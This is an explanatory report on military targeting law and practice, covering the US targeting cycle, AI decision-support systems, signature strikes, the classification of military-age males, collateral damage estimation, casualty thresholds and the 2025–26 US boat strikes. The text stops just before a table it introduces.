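# Human judgement, dehumanising language and automation in military targeting

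## How does a military decide whom and what to attack?

Military targeting is how armed forces choose people and objects to attack and match a weapon, or some other means, to each. Commanders make these choices within the limits of the law of war, using work prepared by intelligence analysts, lawyers and weapons specialists. Armed forces have used software for much of the record-keeping for years. More recently, journalists and researchers have reported that armed forces also use artificial intelligence (AI) to propose targets. People disagree about whether this makes civilians safer or puts them in more danger.

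### The legal rules

The rules on targeting come from international humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that govern conduct in war. Many of them are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the Protocol's duty to verify targets is probably also customary law and would therefore apply in civil wars as well as wars between states.

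Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians as such. An army may bomb an ammunition depot but not the bakery across the road. An object counts as military if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage. An object's status can change within a day. A school becomes a lawful target when troops take up positions in it, and may stop being one when they leave. The United States reads the definition broadly. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual of targeting doctrine, extends it to objects that help an enemy sustain a war, wording that the treaty does not contain.

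The treaty directs attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. A drone crew that cannot tell whether a man at the roadside is burying a bomb or clearing a drain must treat him as a civilian. Civilians lose their protection only while they take part directly in hostilities. A farmer is a lawful target while he fires a mortar at a convoy, but having once sold bread to the gunners does not make him one. Who else a military may label a fighter is a separate and much disputed question.

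Even a lawful target may have civilians near it. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. For example, a commander who expects to destroy a full apartment block to kill one sentry must not attack. The rule sets no numerical limit on civilian casualties, though some militaries use their own casualty thresholds.

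Attackers must also take precautions. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. For example, they might bomb the depot at night, after its civilian workers have gone home.

The rules on proportionality and precautions concern what attackers expected and what they could feasibly have done beforehand. The number of civilians killed therefore cannot alone show whether a strike was lawful, since it can be high in a lawful strike or zero in an unlawful one that missed.

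### One target through the US cycle

In an invented case, analysts suspect that an armed group stores rockets in a warehouse at the edge of a town, and a family lives next door. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the work on such a target into six phases, some of which run at the same time. In the first phase, before anyone has looked at the warehouse, the officer in charge of the whole operation (the joint force commander) sets objectives and priorities and decides who may approve what.

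Analysts nominate targets in the second phase. They study the enemy as a set of systems, such as air defence, fuel supply, or an insurgency's leadership and money, and look for the parts whose loss would matter most. They search databases for candidates and model how losing one part would affect the rest. In 2018 the main US database of military and target intelligence replicated continuously across hundreds of sites, which let everyone work from the same record but would also spread any outdated entry. When an analyst nominates the warehouse, staff open an electronic folder for its intelligence, planning notes and legal information.

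The next step may be target vetting, a check that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current. In US doctrine this step is optional. The commander asks the intelligence agencies to vet targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or that may also serve civilians. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the risky cases. The commander does not have to follow the agencies' findings. The arrangement depends on somebody recognising that a target is doubtful, so a warehouse that has become a clinic may go unvetted if nobody suspects the change.

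Every candidate target must pass validation. A board or similar body confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when forces may fight. The staff judge advocate, the command's military lawyer, reviews the selection of targets and advises the commander, who makes the decision. Staff also maintain a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. In the 2018 doctrine, people do the vetting and the legal review, using folders that software has assembled.

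In the third phase, specialists use software to work out which combinations of weapon and aircraft would suit the target. Trained and certified staff then produce a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm from the strike, for each type of weapon being considered. For the warehouse, a smaller bomb might spare the house next door. The commander uses the estimate to judge proportionality, but the Joint Chiefs insist that the decision must not rest "solely" on "a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds the criteria set for the region, the case goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

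Approval follows in the fourth phase. The commanders of the air, land and sea forces nominate validated targets for a given period, and their staffs merge the nominations into one ranked list. The joint force commander (or a delegate) then approves, amends or rejects the list. The intelligence agencies should have another chance to raise concerns at this point, especially if a long time has passed since validation. Software sends the approved list and the resulting orders to the units.

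In the fifth phase, the unit that will carry out the strike plans the mission in detail. Its planners and crews are supposed to confirm that the warehouse is where the folder places it and that hitting it still serves the objective. If it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful, they must cancel or suspend the attack. In the sixth phase, after the strike, analysts assess the damage, the weapon's performance and the harm to civilians, and may recommend a second strike. Their reports automatically update the databases from which the next round of targeting starts, so if the analysts miss a death in the neighbouring house, the databases will omit it too.

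The Joint Chiefs wanted commanders to automate these steps where possible. They warned, however, that no single tool ran the whole process in 2018 and that staff should not rely on the tools for expertise they lacked. In their example, if one computer passes weather data straight to another, the officer who receives it may not know whether a forecaster has reviewed it, and may make a risky decision using figures that are wrong or out of date.

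### Deliberate and dynamic targets

The warehouse is a deliberate target because staff knew of it in advance and prepared the strike. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that come up, or become reachable, during the current period of operations, usually 24 hours. For example, a drone crew over the same town might see men loading what look like rockets onto a truck that is not on any target list. The steps are then to find the target, fix its identity and position, track it, decide on it, engage it and assess the result. The deciding step includes validation, the legal and no-strike checks, the collateral damage estimate, the choice of weapon and the approval, and staff may do these in parallel. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can go through most of the sequence alone, sometimes in minutes, with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "a much abbreviated coordination and approval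 process".

The law and, formally, the standard of diligence are the same for deliberate and dynamic targets, but staff can gather less detail before striking a dynamic one. For a small class of urgent targets, which only the joint force commander may designate, doctrine explicitly allows less caution for the sake of speed. In a major campaign, the commander may accept more risk to civilians to hit, for example, weapons of mass destruction quickly. Deliberate and dynamic targeting also overlap, since planners can prepare an attack on a known missile launcher days ahead and leave the timing open until the launcher appears. Software's strongest appeal is its speed, and the Joint Chiefs considered a fast, automated flow of information even more critical for dynamic targets than for deliberate ones.

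### Software that advises and weapons that select

Public argument about AI in war has centred on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that people program target profiles in advance, and the weapon's sensors and software match these profiles against what they detect. A weapon can still be autonomous if an operator monitors it and can override it. It also doesn't have to use AI, and some classifications include landmines.

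An AI decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally decides. It may also estimate collateral damage or suggest a course of action. Decision-support systems can be used in several phases of targeting, including the early ones in which analysts draw up target lists, whereas autonomous weapons operate only while a mission is being carried out. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier can attack it at once, but if a decision-support system makes that mistake, people on the bus die only if somebody acts on the recommendation.

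How much protection the person who takes the last step provides is contested. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an operator who relies too heavily on the system can become a passive approver of its output, which blurs the line between the two kinds of system. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) go further, arguing from reported Israeli practice since October 2023 that such systems already play a part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. The factual basis of the most detailed press account is disputed. But their objection to treating the word "support" as reassuring holds even if the reports are wrong, because the definition settles only who takes the last step, not how much that person examines first.

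Wolf illustrates the difficulty by dividing the use of such a system into stages. Suppose a military is fighting an armed group. Someone first decides that all the group's active members are lawful targets. Someone then decides whether soldiers who meet residents face to face, analysts who read files, or software will distinguish members from other residents. If it is software, someone selects the features it will use to sort people. The system then classifies a particular man as a member, and the attackers still have to identify and locate him. Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, so an officer who checks only that the man in the street is the man on the list has left the earlier choices unverified.

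### Four measures of civilian harm

Whether any of this raises or lowers civilian harm depends partly on how harm is measured. The simplest measure is total civilian deaths, which can also be divided by the number of strikes. Another is the share of strikes that harm civilians, in which a strike that wounds one person counts the same as one that kills fifty. A fourth is the civilian share of all deaths, which compares civilians with fighters but does not reflect the number of strikes.

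One of these measures can rise while another falls. In the invented figures below, a military adopts software that finds more targets and carries out five times as many strikes the following year.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 500 |
| Fighters killed | 140 | 300 |
| Total civilian deaths | 60 | 150 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Share of strikes that harm civilians | 20% (20 strikes) | 15% (75 strikes) |
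| Civilian share of all the dead | 30% | 33% |

The average strike killed half as many civilians as before, but two and a half times as many civilians died overall, so a spokesman and a critic could truthfully give opposite accounts. The civilian share of the dead also rose slightly, because the extra strikes hit less important targets and killed fewer fighters each. None of these figures shows that the software caused the changes. The commander may have relaxed the casualty threshold in the same year, or the fighting may have moved from open country into a city.

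The measures also depend on different records, some of which are easier to distort than others. Deaths per strike falls if a military starts counting each bomb, rather than each raid, as a strike. The civilian share of the dead depends on who counts as a fighter, so a military can lower it by recording every dead man as a fighter, even if it kills just as many civilians.

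## Who is treated as a combatant?

Before soldiers can attack a man as a fighter, or record him as one after his death, somebody has to put him in a category. In targeting, a category has conditions for entry, such as carrying a rifle for an armed group, and a consequence, such as the loss of protection from attack. If officials loosen the conditions, more people become targets even though nobody's behaviour has changed. Officials can also keep the conditions the same and attach a heavier consequence, for instance by letting soldiers treat everyone in the category "male and apparently over sixteen" as a fighter.

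### Five labels

In the law of war, a combatant is, roughly, a member of the armed forces of a state that is fighting another state. The enemy may attack him even while he sleeps in barracks. If the enemy captures him, he becomes a prisoner of war, and no court may punish him merely for fighting. Everyone else is a civilian and loses protection from attack only by taking a direct part in hostilities. Groups such as al-Qaeda fit this scheme badly because their members belong to no state's army. Many lawyers therefore treat a member as a lawful target at all times if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning his regular role in the group is to fight.

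The treaties barely define direct participation, so people can disagree about whether it includes helping fighters without shooting. Shoker's doctoral thesis, *Military-Age Males in U.S Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare* (2018), draws on documents and on interviews with people who had served in US operations. It reports that under earlier US precedents, a child who carried weapons or messages did not take a direct part, but that delivering munitions did count in the prosecution of Salem Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's driver.

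An "unlawful combatant" is someone who fights without the legal right to do so. The US Supreme Court used the phrase in 1942, in *Ex parte Quirin*, when it let a military commission try German saboteurs who had changed into civilian clothes. The George W. Bush administration revived the idea after the attacks of 11 September 2001. As Shoker recounts, the White House announced in 2002 that captured Taliban fighters were not prisoners of war, because the Taliban had not distinguished themselves from Afghan civilians. It said the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war did not apply to al-Qaeda at all, because al-Qaeda was an international terrorist group. The label matters mainly after capture, since a person who takes a direct part in hostilities can already be attacked.

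"Enemy combatant" is a broader term than "combatant". For the tribunals it set up at Guantanamo Bay in 2004, the Defense Department defined it to include people who had belonged to or supported the Taliban, al-Qaeda or associated forces, so even a cook could qualify. The government used the label to hold people without a criminal trial, and it has since been used to justify killing people.

"Militant" has no settled legal meaning, but officials use the word and journalists repeat it. A 2014 column in The Intercept collected headlines in which Reuters, the Associated Press and others announced the deaths of "militants" in Pakistan, although the reporters did not know who had died. Noor Behram, a photographer who visited about a hundred strike sites in North Waziristan, had learned from editors that long hair and a beard were enough to make a dead fruit seller look like a militant, so he began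 to focus on photographing dead children. The column is a polemic, but readers can easily check its complaint about the headlines against the examples it prints.

"Military-aged male" is a label that militaries apply to men and older boys, including civilians, based on their sex and apparent age. The Geneva Conventions do not use the term. Shoker traces it back at least to the Vietnam War, where Colin Powell served as a young officer. Powell wrote in his memoirs that a helicopter crew who saw a suspicious peasant of military age would fire in front of him. If he moved, they took this as hostile intent and fired at him. Before the 2004 assault on the Iraqi city of Fallujah, US forces let women and children leave but made men aged 16 to 55 stay, including civilians, so that insurgents could not escape.

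One soldier Shoker interviewed, who had served in Afghanistan, insisted that the label did not imply "combatant". Shoker argues that it marks men as likely to become violent, and so exposes them to searches, surveillance and, in some circumstances, attack. In parts of Afghanistan, patrols lined up all the men of a village to scan their irises and fingerprints. One scanner showed a rising percentage chance that a goatherd was on a watch list. The figure never reached 100%, but the soldiers took him away for questioning.

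| Label | Who applies it | Usual evidence | What the person loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatant | States, under the treaties | Membership of armed forces, normally visible from a uniform | Protection from attack, until surrender, capture or disabling wounds |
| Unlawful combatant | US officials and courts | Fighting out of uniform or outside a recognised force | Prisoner-of-war status and immunity from trial for fighting |
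| Enemy combatant | The US executive | Intelligence about membership or support | Liberty without trial and, in recent use, protection from attack |
| Militant | Officials, then journalists | Often an unnamed official's word | Nothing in law, but often a place in reports of civilian deaths |
| Military-aged male | Soldiers, drone crews and analysts | Sex and apparent age | Nothing in law, but in practice freedom of movement and some of the benefit of the doubt |

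### Signature strikes

US officials used the term "personality strike" for a strike meant to kill a particular person outside a conventional battlefield. In the procedure that Shoker describes, they first compiled a file on the person, condensed it into a "baseball card" and sent it to the president. Once they had approval, they usually had sixty days to carry out the strike before they needed a new authorisation.

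In a signature strike, drone crews and analysts watch people whose identity they do not know and attack if their behaviour matches a pattern, or signature, that the analysts associate with fighters. The Bush administration introduced the method in Pakistan in 2008. According to a *New Yorker* article quoted by The Intercept, operators could now fire on armed military-aged males who were engaged in suspicious activity or associated with it. A Bush official described the test as a sort of "reasonable man" standard, under which operators could hit a target if doing so seemed reasonable. The Obama administration kept the method and renamed it the "terrorist attack disruption strike".

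The government has never published the signatures, so outsiders rely on leaks and interviews. Analysts studied "patterns of life", which include where a person goes, whom he meets and which phones are near his. They looked for couriers, because fighters who feared interception had stopped using phones. A National Security Agency program called SKYNET combined more than eighty factors, including travel and visits to airports, to rate how likely people were to be insurgents. Ars Technica reported in 2016 that, among travellers between Peshawar and Lahore, SKYNET gave its highest rating to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. Zaidan's job included interviewing insurgents, and he moved about much as they did.

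Fighters are usually a small minority of the people under observation, so even a signature that matches most fighters and few other people can produce mostly false suspects. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 men live in a district and 200 of them are fighters. A signature matches 90% of the fighters and 5% of the other men. Analysts who rely on it will pick out 180 fighters and 490 others, so nearly three-quarters of their suspects are not fighters. If they then require a second indicator with the same error rates, 162 fighters and about 25 others remain, and 87% of the suspects are fighters. Corroboration is therefore worth the delay, but the improvement depends on the two indicators failing for different reasons. A taxi driver who takes fighters as passengers may match on his phone records, his route and the people he is seen with, all because of his job.

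The evidence required before a strike seems to have varied. A soldier who served in Afghanistan in 2010 told Shoker that his unit could strike only if it had three separate reports that did not contradict one another. A drone crew member recalled, without being certain of the figure, that crews could strike once they were more than 45% sure that the men they were watching were not civilians. Under that rule, a crew could kill people who were more likely to be civilians than fighters. The rule is known only from this anonymous recollection, and no published document supports it. The Obama administration's 2013 policy for strikes outside areas of active hostilities called for "near certainty" that non-combatants would not be hurt, but it did not mention signature strikes.

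### Inferring status from conduct

The military case for judging people by what they do is that insurgents may not wear the uniforms that let soldiers recognise their enemies and leave other people alone. When insurgents dress as farmers, conduct may be the best evidence available, and waiting for better evidence can be fatal. Powell defended the practice in Vietnam by recalling a battalion commander he knew, who was killed by a sniper while observing military-aged males from a helicopter. The rule on direct participation in hostilities also depends on conduct, so a soldier may shoot a stranger who is setting up a mortar without knowing who he is.

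Officials have extended the argument to the company people keep. One told the *New York Times* in 2012 that al-Qaeda was insular and paranoid, and that innocent neighbours did not hitch rides to the border in trucks full of guns and bombs. The inference is reasonable for a truckload of bombs, but much weaker when the suspicious act is something that civilians in a war zone also do, such as travelling in a group or visiting a relative who is under surveillance. In parts of Pakistan and Yemen, most men own guns. Defenders of signature strikes replied that a man had to do something suspicious beyond carrying one. Yet one of Shoker's interviewees said that the target's being a man with a gun had contributed to a strike in which the interviewee fired.

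Being male can make someone more likely to be treated as a combatant, even though it is not conduct. Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, has said that his officers normally held fire if women and children were in the shot. A woman beside a suspect could therefore stop an attack, while a man in the same place might be taken for an accomplice. Drone crews relied on this difference, and several told Shoker that they could tell men from women by their gait. Allegiance was much harder to see, which made sex a tempting substitute for it. A later section covers how reviewers make that substitution during a live operation, as happened at Uruzgan in Afghanistan in 2010.

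### The presumption of civilian status

Attackers need a rule for cases in which the evidence does not settle whether someone is a civilian. Additional Protocol I resolves doubt in favour of civilian status, but the United States has not ratified it. In 2015, the first edition of the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* stated that under customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, "no presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". It allowed commanders to act on the information they had in doubtful cases, but not on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations".

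Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, give the reasons for that position in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023). The department's lawyers thought a presumption would require more certainty than is possible in war. They also feared it would reward an enemy for hiding among civilians, and so endanger more civilians. Hays Parks, an army lawyer and combat veteran who contributed to drafts of the manual, had complained that the Protocol's rule shifts the whole burden onto the attacking force.

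In July 2023 the department reversed its position. Caroline Krass, then its general counsel, announced the change in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. Decision-makers must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The department also added a section on feasible steps to verify a target. Krass stressed that commanders could still make timely decisions in good faith, and a footnote in the manual warns against applying courtroom rules of evidence. The 2023 wording appears to be current.

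Nasu and Watts think the new text goes further than the Protocol, whose rule applies only when there is doubt. Several states that have ratified the Protocol read even that narrowly. Britain confines the rule to "substantial doubt", and Norway weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. The American presumption, by contrast, is the starting point for every decision. Nasu and Watts ask whether it will make soldiers hesitate, and whether a soldier may aim or measure the range before overcoming it. Duke University's *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that the change could endanger both groups. An analysis in Lawfare argues that the change is smaller than it looks, because the earlier manual allowed attacks only on military objectives and so already came close to stating the presumption.

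The practical difference is greatest for a man about whom the crew knows almost nothing. Neither text allows them to attack him on a guess, but the 2023 text requires information indicating that he is a fighter. A lack of information that he is a civilian does not meet that requirement. Being a man of fighting age should not be enough either, since that describes most male civilians in any country. How much information is enough remains a matter of judgement, though, and the manual is guidance for the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA, which carried out many of the signature strikes.

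### Counting men after their deaths

The presumption of civilian status concerns the decision to attack. When classifying the dead, the Obama administration reportedly assumed the reverse. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the administration's method "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants". According to the passage that The Intercept quotes, the exception was for men whom explicit intelligence cleared after their deaths. Some CIA officials disliked the method. One called it "guilt by association" and thought it had produced deceptive estimates.

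The White House responded in a May 2013 fact sheet on its strike policy that males of military age could be non-combatants and that officials did not deem all such men near a target to be combatants. This contradicts the newspaper's account if "all" is read literally. The White House did not explain what evidence officials needed to classify an unidentified dead man as a combatant or a non-combatant, and the count depends on that standard.

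An invented strike shows the size of the effect. It kills one known fighter, five unidentified men, two women and two children.

| | Unidentified men counted as combatants | Unidentified men counted as civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Combatant deaths | 6 | 1 |
| Civilian deaths | 4 | 9 |
| Civilian share of the dead | 40% | 90% |

Both totals rest on a default assumption about the five men. If two of them were fighters, seven civilians died, and neither rule produces that number. A report that listed one fighter, four civilians and five people of unknown status would be less tidy but would show readers how much the military knew. The default also tends to remain in place because somebody has to find the evidence to change it. In a remote district with no friendly troops, investigators may never speak to the families.

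Suppose the same force carries out nine more strikes, each of which kills one known fighter and five unidentified men. Under the first rule, the ten strikes killed four civilians out of 64 dead, or 6%, and nine of the ten harmed no civilians, so a spokesman could call the campaign extraordinarily precise. Under the second rule, the same strikes killed 54 civilians, or 84% of the dead, and every strike harmed some. A missile is precise in one sense if it hits the spot its crew aimed at, but the low civilian count also makes it look as if it killed the right people.

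Shoker notes that the CIA claimed to have killed no civilians by drone in 2011, and that in 2012 US officials put civilian deaths in "single digits". In 2016 the US government published figures for 2009 to 2015 covering Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya. It acknowledged between 64 and 116 civilian deaths, whereas the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which compiles reports of strikes, estimated between 380 and 801. Their minimum figures for all deaths were much closer, at 2,436 and 2,753 respectively. Based on these minimums, civilians were about 3% of the dead in the government's count and about 14% in the Bureau's.

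Because the totals are so close, the dispute is mostly about who the dead were. Shoker attributes the gap to the exclusion of men and boys. The pattern fits her explanation but does not prove it, since the government may also have had intelligence about some of the dead that the Bureau lacked. The Bureau's own figures can also be misused to overstate civilian deaths. In 2014 it found that fewer than 4% of the people killed by drones in Pakistan were identified in available records as named members of al-Qaeda. The rest may include unnamed fighters, from al-Qaeda or other groups, but critics sometimes cite such figures as if they were all civilians.

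Shoker also argues that leaving men out of the count changes decisions before a strike. If planners expect four civilian deaths instead of nine, an attack is easier to approve as proportionate. This is plausible, but the 2012 report described a way of counting bodies, and there is less documentation of whether planners used the same default in their forecasts.

### The boat strikes

Since September 2025 the US military has been attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reports a strike that killed six people on 30 November 2026. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) describes it as the 73rd strike the military had disclosed and cites total death counts of at least 246 from the Associated Press and at least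 249 from UPI.

US Southern Command, which directs the campaign, calls the dead "narco-terrorists". After three strikes in February 2026, it announced that it had killed "eleven male narco-terrorists" (Bertrand, 2026, *US military says it killed 11 people in strikes*). The term accuses them of both crime and political violence, but by itself it has no effect under the law of war. The administration's legal case relies instead on classing people as enemy combatants. Bertrand describes a classified opinion from late 2025 in which the administration did this for those on a secret list of at least two dozen cartels and suspected traffickers. President Trump has said that the United States is in an "armed conflict" with cartels, and his administration defends the strikes as lawful self-defence.

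Officials must make several inferences to treat the people on a speedboat as enemy combatants. They must infer from the boat's presence on a smuggling route that it is carrying drugs, and that the people aboard know this and work for a group on the list. They must also infer that the group is at war with the United States and that the people aboard are among its fighters. CBS News' *U.S. military strikes 3 more alleged drug boats in Latin American waters* (2026) noted that the military usually cited known smuggling routes and published videos of the explosions, but offered no evidence that these boats carried drugs. Southern Command says it has confirmed intelligence. Since it did not name the six people it killed in November, outsiders cannot tell whether it knew who they were or was relying on something like a signature.

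Many legal experts and Democratic members of Congress reject the claim that there is an armed conflict, pointing out that Congress has not authorised a war against cartels. If they are right, the law of war does not apply and the people on the boats are criminal suspects, whom the authorities may arrest but may not kill for the offence alone. The United States treated smugglers this way before September 2025, and the Coast Guard still intercepts boats in the eastern Pacific without lethal force. A further objection is that, even in an armed conflict, transporting cocaine is not fighting and is further from combat than Hamdan's delivery of munitions. The broad American definition of military objectives might cover a cargo that funds an enemy's war, but it applies to objects and does not make the crew fighters.

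The treatment of survivors has added to the doubts. On 2 September 2025, in the campaign's first attack, the military killed two survivors with a second strike. The administration and many Republicans called this legal and necessary, while critics called it murder or a war crime. The law of war forbids attacks on shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting, so labelling the survivors "enemy combatants" would not by itself make the second strike legal. After a strike on 16 October, the Navy picked up two men and the government sent them home. CBS News' *Alleged drug smugglers jumped overboard in latest boat strikes, U.S. military says* observed that this prompted questions about how dangerous such men were. A government would normally detain an enemy combatant or prosecute a trafficker.

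Outside bodies have begun to examine the labels. Ben Saul, a United Nations special rapporteur, counted 68 boat strikes and at least 223 deaths up to August 2026, and concluded that the attacks were unlawful and plausibly amounted to crimes against humanity. Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026), which relays his findings from the news site Task & Purpose, also describes two lawsuits. The families of two Trinidadian men who died in October 2025 have sued the US government for wrongful death. In November 2026 a group of Ecuadorian fishermen filed the first lawsuit by survivors. They allege that in March, hours after Ecuador's navy had inspected their boat and found no contraband, two armed drones from a US vessel hit it and severely burned two of its 17 crew.

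## How do planners decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable?

When there are civilians near a target, planners forecast how many of them the attack will harm, and a commander decides whether the target is worth that harm. The US military makes the forecast using a technical procedure with tables and fixed distances. The law leaves the decision to the commander's judgement, although for some years the military also attached a number to it.

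### The term "collateral damage"

The phrase "collateral damage" seems to come from nuclear strategy. *collateral damage* (Wilton, 2009) is a reply on the American Dialect Society's mailing list to Jonathan Lighter, who had searched Google Books and tentatively dated the military use to the late 1940s. The phrase then covered all the death, destruction and fallout beyond the immediate target. Shapiro (2002), in *Military Usage of "Collateral Damage"*, found that the economist Thomas Schelling used it in 1961 when discussing how to locate and design strategic forces to minimise such damage. Lighter thinks that senior officers took it up more widely during the Vietnam War and that the public learned it during the Gulf War of 1991.

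Wilton trained as a nuclear target analyst in the mid-1980s. At the time, analysts considered only the blast when planning to destroy a building, and only the radiation from the first minute when planning to kill people. They called fires, fallout and all other effects "collateral damage" and left them out of their calculations. Planners of conventional strikes now do calculate collateral damage.

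The French armed forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), defines collateral damage as the attendant consequences of weapons for civilian populations or structures, so the same term covers killing civilians and damaging buildings. It notes that collateral damage is lawful unless excessive. In *Lethal sterility*, Bachman and Holland (2019) studied six speeches in which Obama administration officials defended drone strikes. The officials described al-Qaeda's victims as men, women and children, but referred to the Pakistanis and Yemenis killed by the strikes only as "collateral damage" and "civilian casualties".

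A blogger at Duck of Minerva searched the Iraq War Logs, a leaked collection of US military field reports, and found that troops generally used the phrase "collateral damage" to explain why they had held their fire, rather than to excuse a death. Troops have a reason to record their restraint, so the logs may overstate how often they held back, but they show that thinking in terms of collateral damage can also lead troops not to attack.

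The term also leaves out how long the harm lasts. A man who loses a leg survives the strike but may never work again. A baby may die of cold the winter after a strike destroys the family's house. Other people may die from dirty water after a bomb breaks the water main, or from treatable wounds after the hospital closes. The proportionality rule covers injuries and damage to civilian objects as well as deaths. It is less settled how far the rule covers later deaths, and a forecast of the people a bomb will hit does not include them.

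### Making the estimate

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American procedure. A classified edition has since replaced it, so some details may have changed. The procedure has five levels, and the analyst stops at the first one that shows an acceptably low risk.

In the invented example from the first section, a warehouse holds rockets and a family lives next door. The analyst confirms that somebody has identified the target, draws its outline on an image and measures outwards by a "collateral effects radius", the distance within which a weapon poses more than a set risk to bystanders. At level 1 this radius is large enough to cover almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. If no civilian buildings or people were inside that area, the estimate would be "low" and the work would end. The family's house is inside,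 so the estimate is "high" and the analyst goes on to the next level.

Level 2 uses a radius for guided weapons in general, and level 3 uses one for the particular weapon. At both levels, the accepted risk is a less than 10% chance that someone standing unprotected on open ground in a summer-weight uniform would be seriously wounded. At level 4, a guided bomb must explode inside the target or below ground, so that walls or earth absorb the fragments. Planners then check whether the blast would do less than 1% structural damage to the house, because the Joint Chiefs assume that people indoors die mainly when buildings collapse. The damage depends partly on what the house is made of. Each restriction shrinks the danger area but can also make the attack less likely to succeed or expose the crew to more risk.

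If the house is still too close, the analyst estimates casualties at level 5. A target that also serves civilians always goes to this level. In simplified form, the analyst multiplies the floor area within the weapon's reach by the population density listed for that type of building at that hour, and then by the share of occupants the weapon is likely to kill or injure. Suppose the house has 200 square metres of floor, and the listed density is four people per 100 square metres at night and one by day. If the weapon would kill or injure half of those inside, the forecast is four casualties at night and one at noon, so planners have a good reason to attack at noon.

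Analysts choose some of the inputs. If the buildings nearby differ in strength, the analyst may base the estimate on the nearest or the weakest, and using the weakest gives a higher figure. The Joint Chiefs ask analysts to be consistent and to tell the commander what they assumed. In urgent cases, aircrew or forward observers can make a rougher "field" estimate, usually by voice. Tank guns and most aircraft cannon need no formal estimate.

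The method also leaves out weapon malfunctions, people walking or driving past, and secondary explosions, which matter a good deal if the target is a rocket warehouse. Analysts must warn the commander if their latest image is at least 90 days old, so a two-month-old image needs no warning, even if refugees have since moved in next door. According to a footnote in the instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. The estimate cannot catch that mistake, so if the warehouse is really a clinic, the analyst will count people nearby without including the patients inside.

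A strike in west Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how much a decision can depend on knowing who is inside a building. A US aircraft dropped a 500-pound-class guided bomb on a building to kill two Islamic State snipers on its second floor. According to the Pentagon's account, as summarised by Defense Daily, the bomb killed the snipers but also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were there, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. The bomb hit where its crew aimed it, and the proportionality judgement may have been reasonable for a building containing only two snipers.

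### From estimate to threshold

The US military called its casualty threshold the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If a strike was expected to kill more civilians than this number, the officer in charge had to seek approval from a higher commander, or in some cases from the defense secretary or the president.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that the limits on civilian deaths grew out of a missed chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the US campaign in Afghanistan, an armed Predator drone found Omar in Kandahar. A military lawyer in Florida refused permission to fire because nobody could prove who the four people around him were. Gersten, who headed the Predator operations cell, was certain they were bodyguards. Some months later, by his account, US Central Command held a conference to set limits in advance.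 A general with a limit of six could then fire without further argument if there were four bystanders on the screen. Bachman and Holland, however, blame Omar's escape on an unclear chain of command and an errant strike. In Gersten's account, the threshold began as a way to free commanders from their lawyers, and people only later came to see it mainly as a protection for civilians.

The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In later campaigns it varied with the target: 30 for Osama bin Laden, but typically zero for a low-level commander. It stayed at zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until the military relaxed its rules at the end of 2016. The Pentagon dropped the thresholds from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman said it had not found them "effective or useful". Reporters have attributed far higher limits to Israel's campaign in Gaza, which a later section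 covers.

The law requires commanders to compare expected harm with expected advantage, whereas a threshold has them compare expected harm with a fixed number. Under a threshold of 15, an attack expected to kill 14 people to destroy one mortar could still be unlawful, and one expected to kill 16 could be lawful if it prevented a missile attack on a city. Formally the two are compatible, because the threshold determines only who must approve the strike, and the commander must still judge proportionality below it. A limit of zero is also much stricter than the law. The Pentagon told Savage, in *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, that its policies often went further than the law requires. David Deptula, a retired general, objects to the zero limit for that reason, and argues that it prolonged the war against Islamic State and gave the group more time to commit atrocities.

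### A hundred strikes without a breach

Thresholds apply to one strike at a time. In the invented campaign below, the threshold is 15 expected civilian deaths, and a commander approves 100 strikes, none expected to kill more than 11 civilians. The last two columns show what happens if four times as many people are at home as the population table assumes, perhaps because families have fled there from the front.

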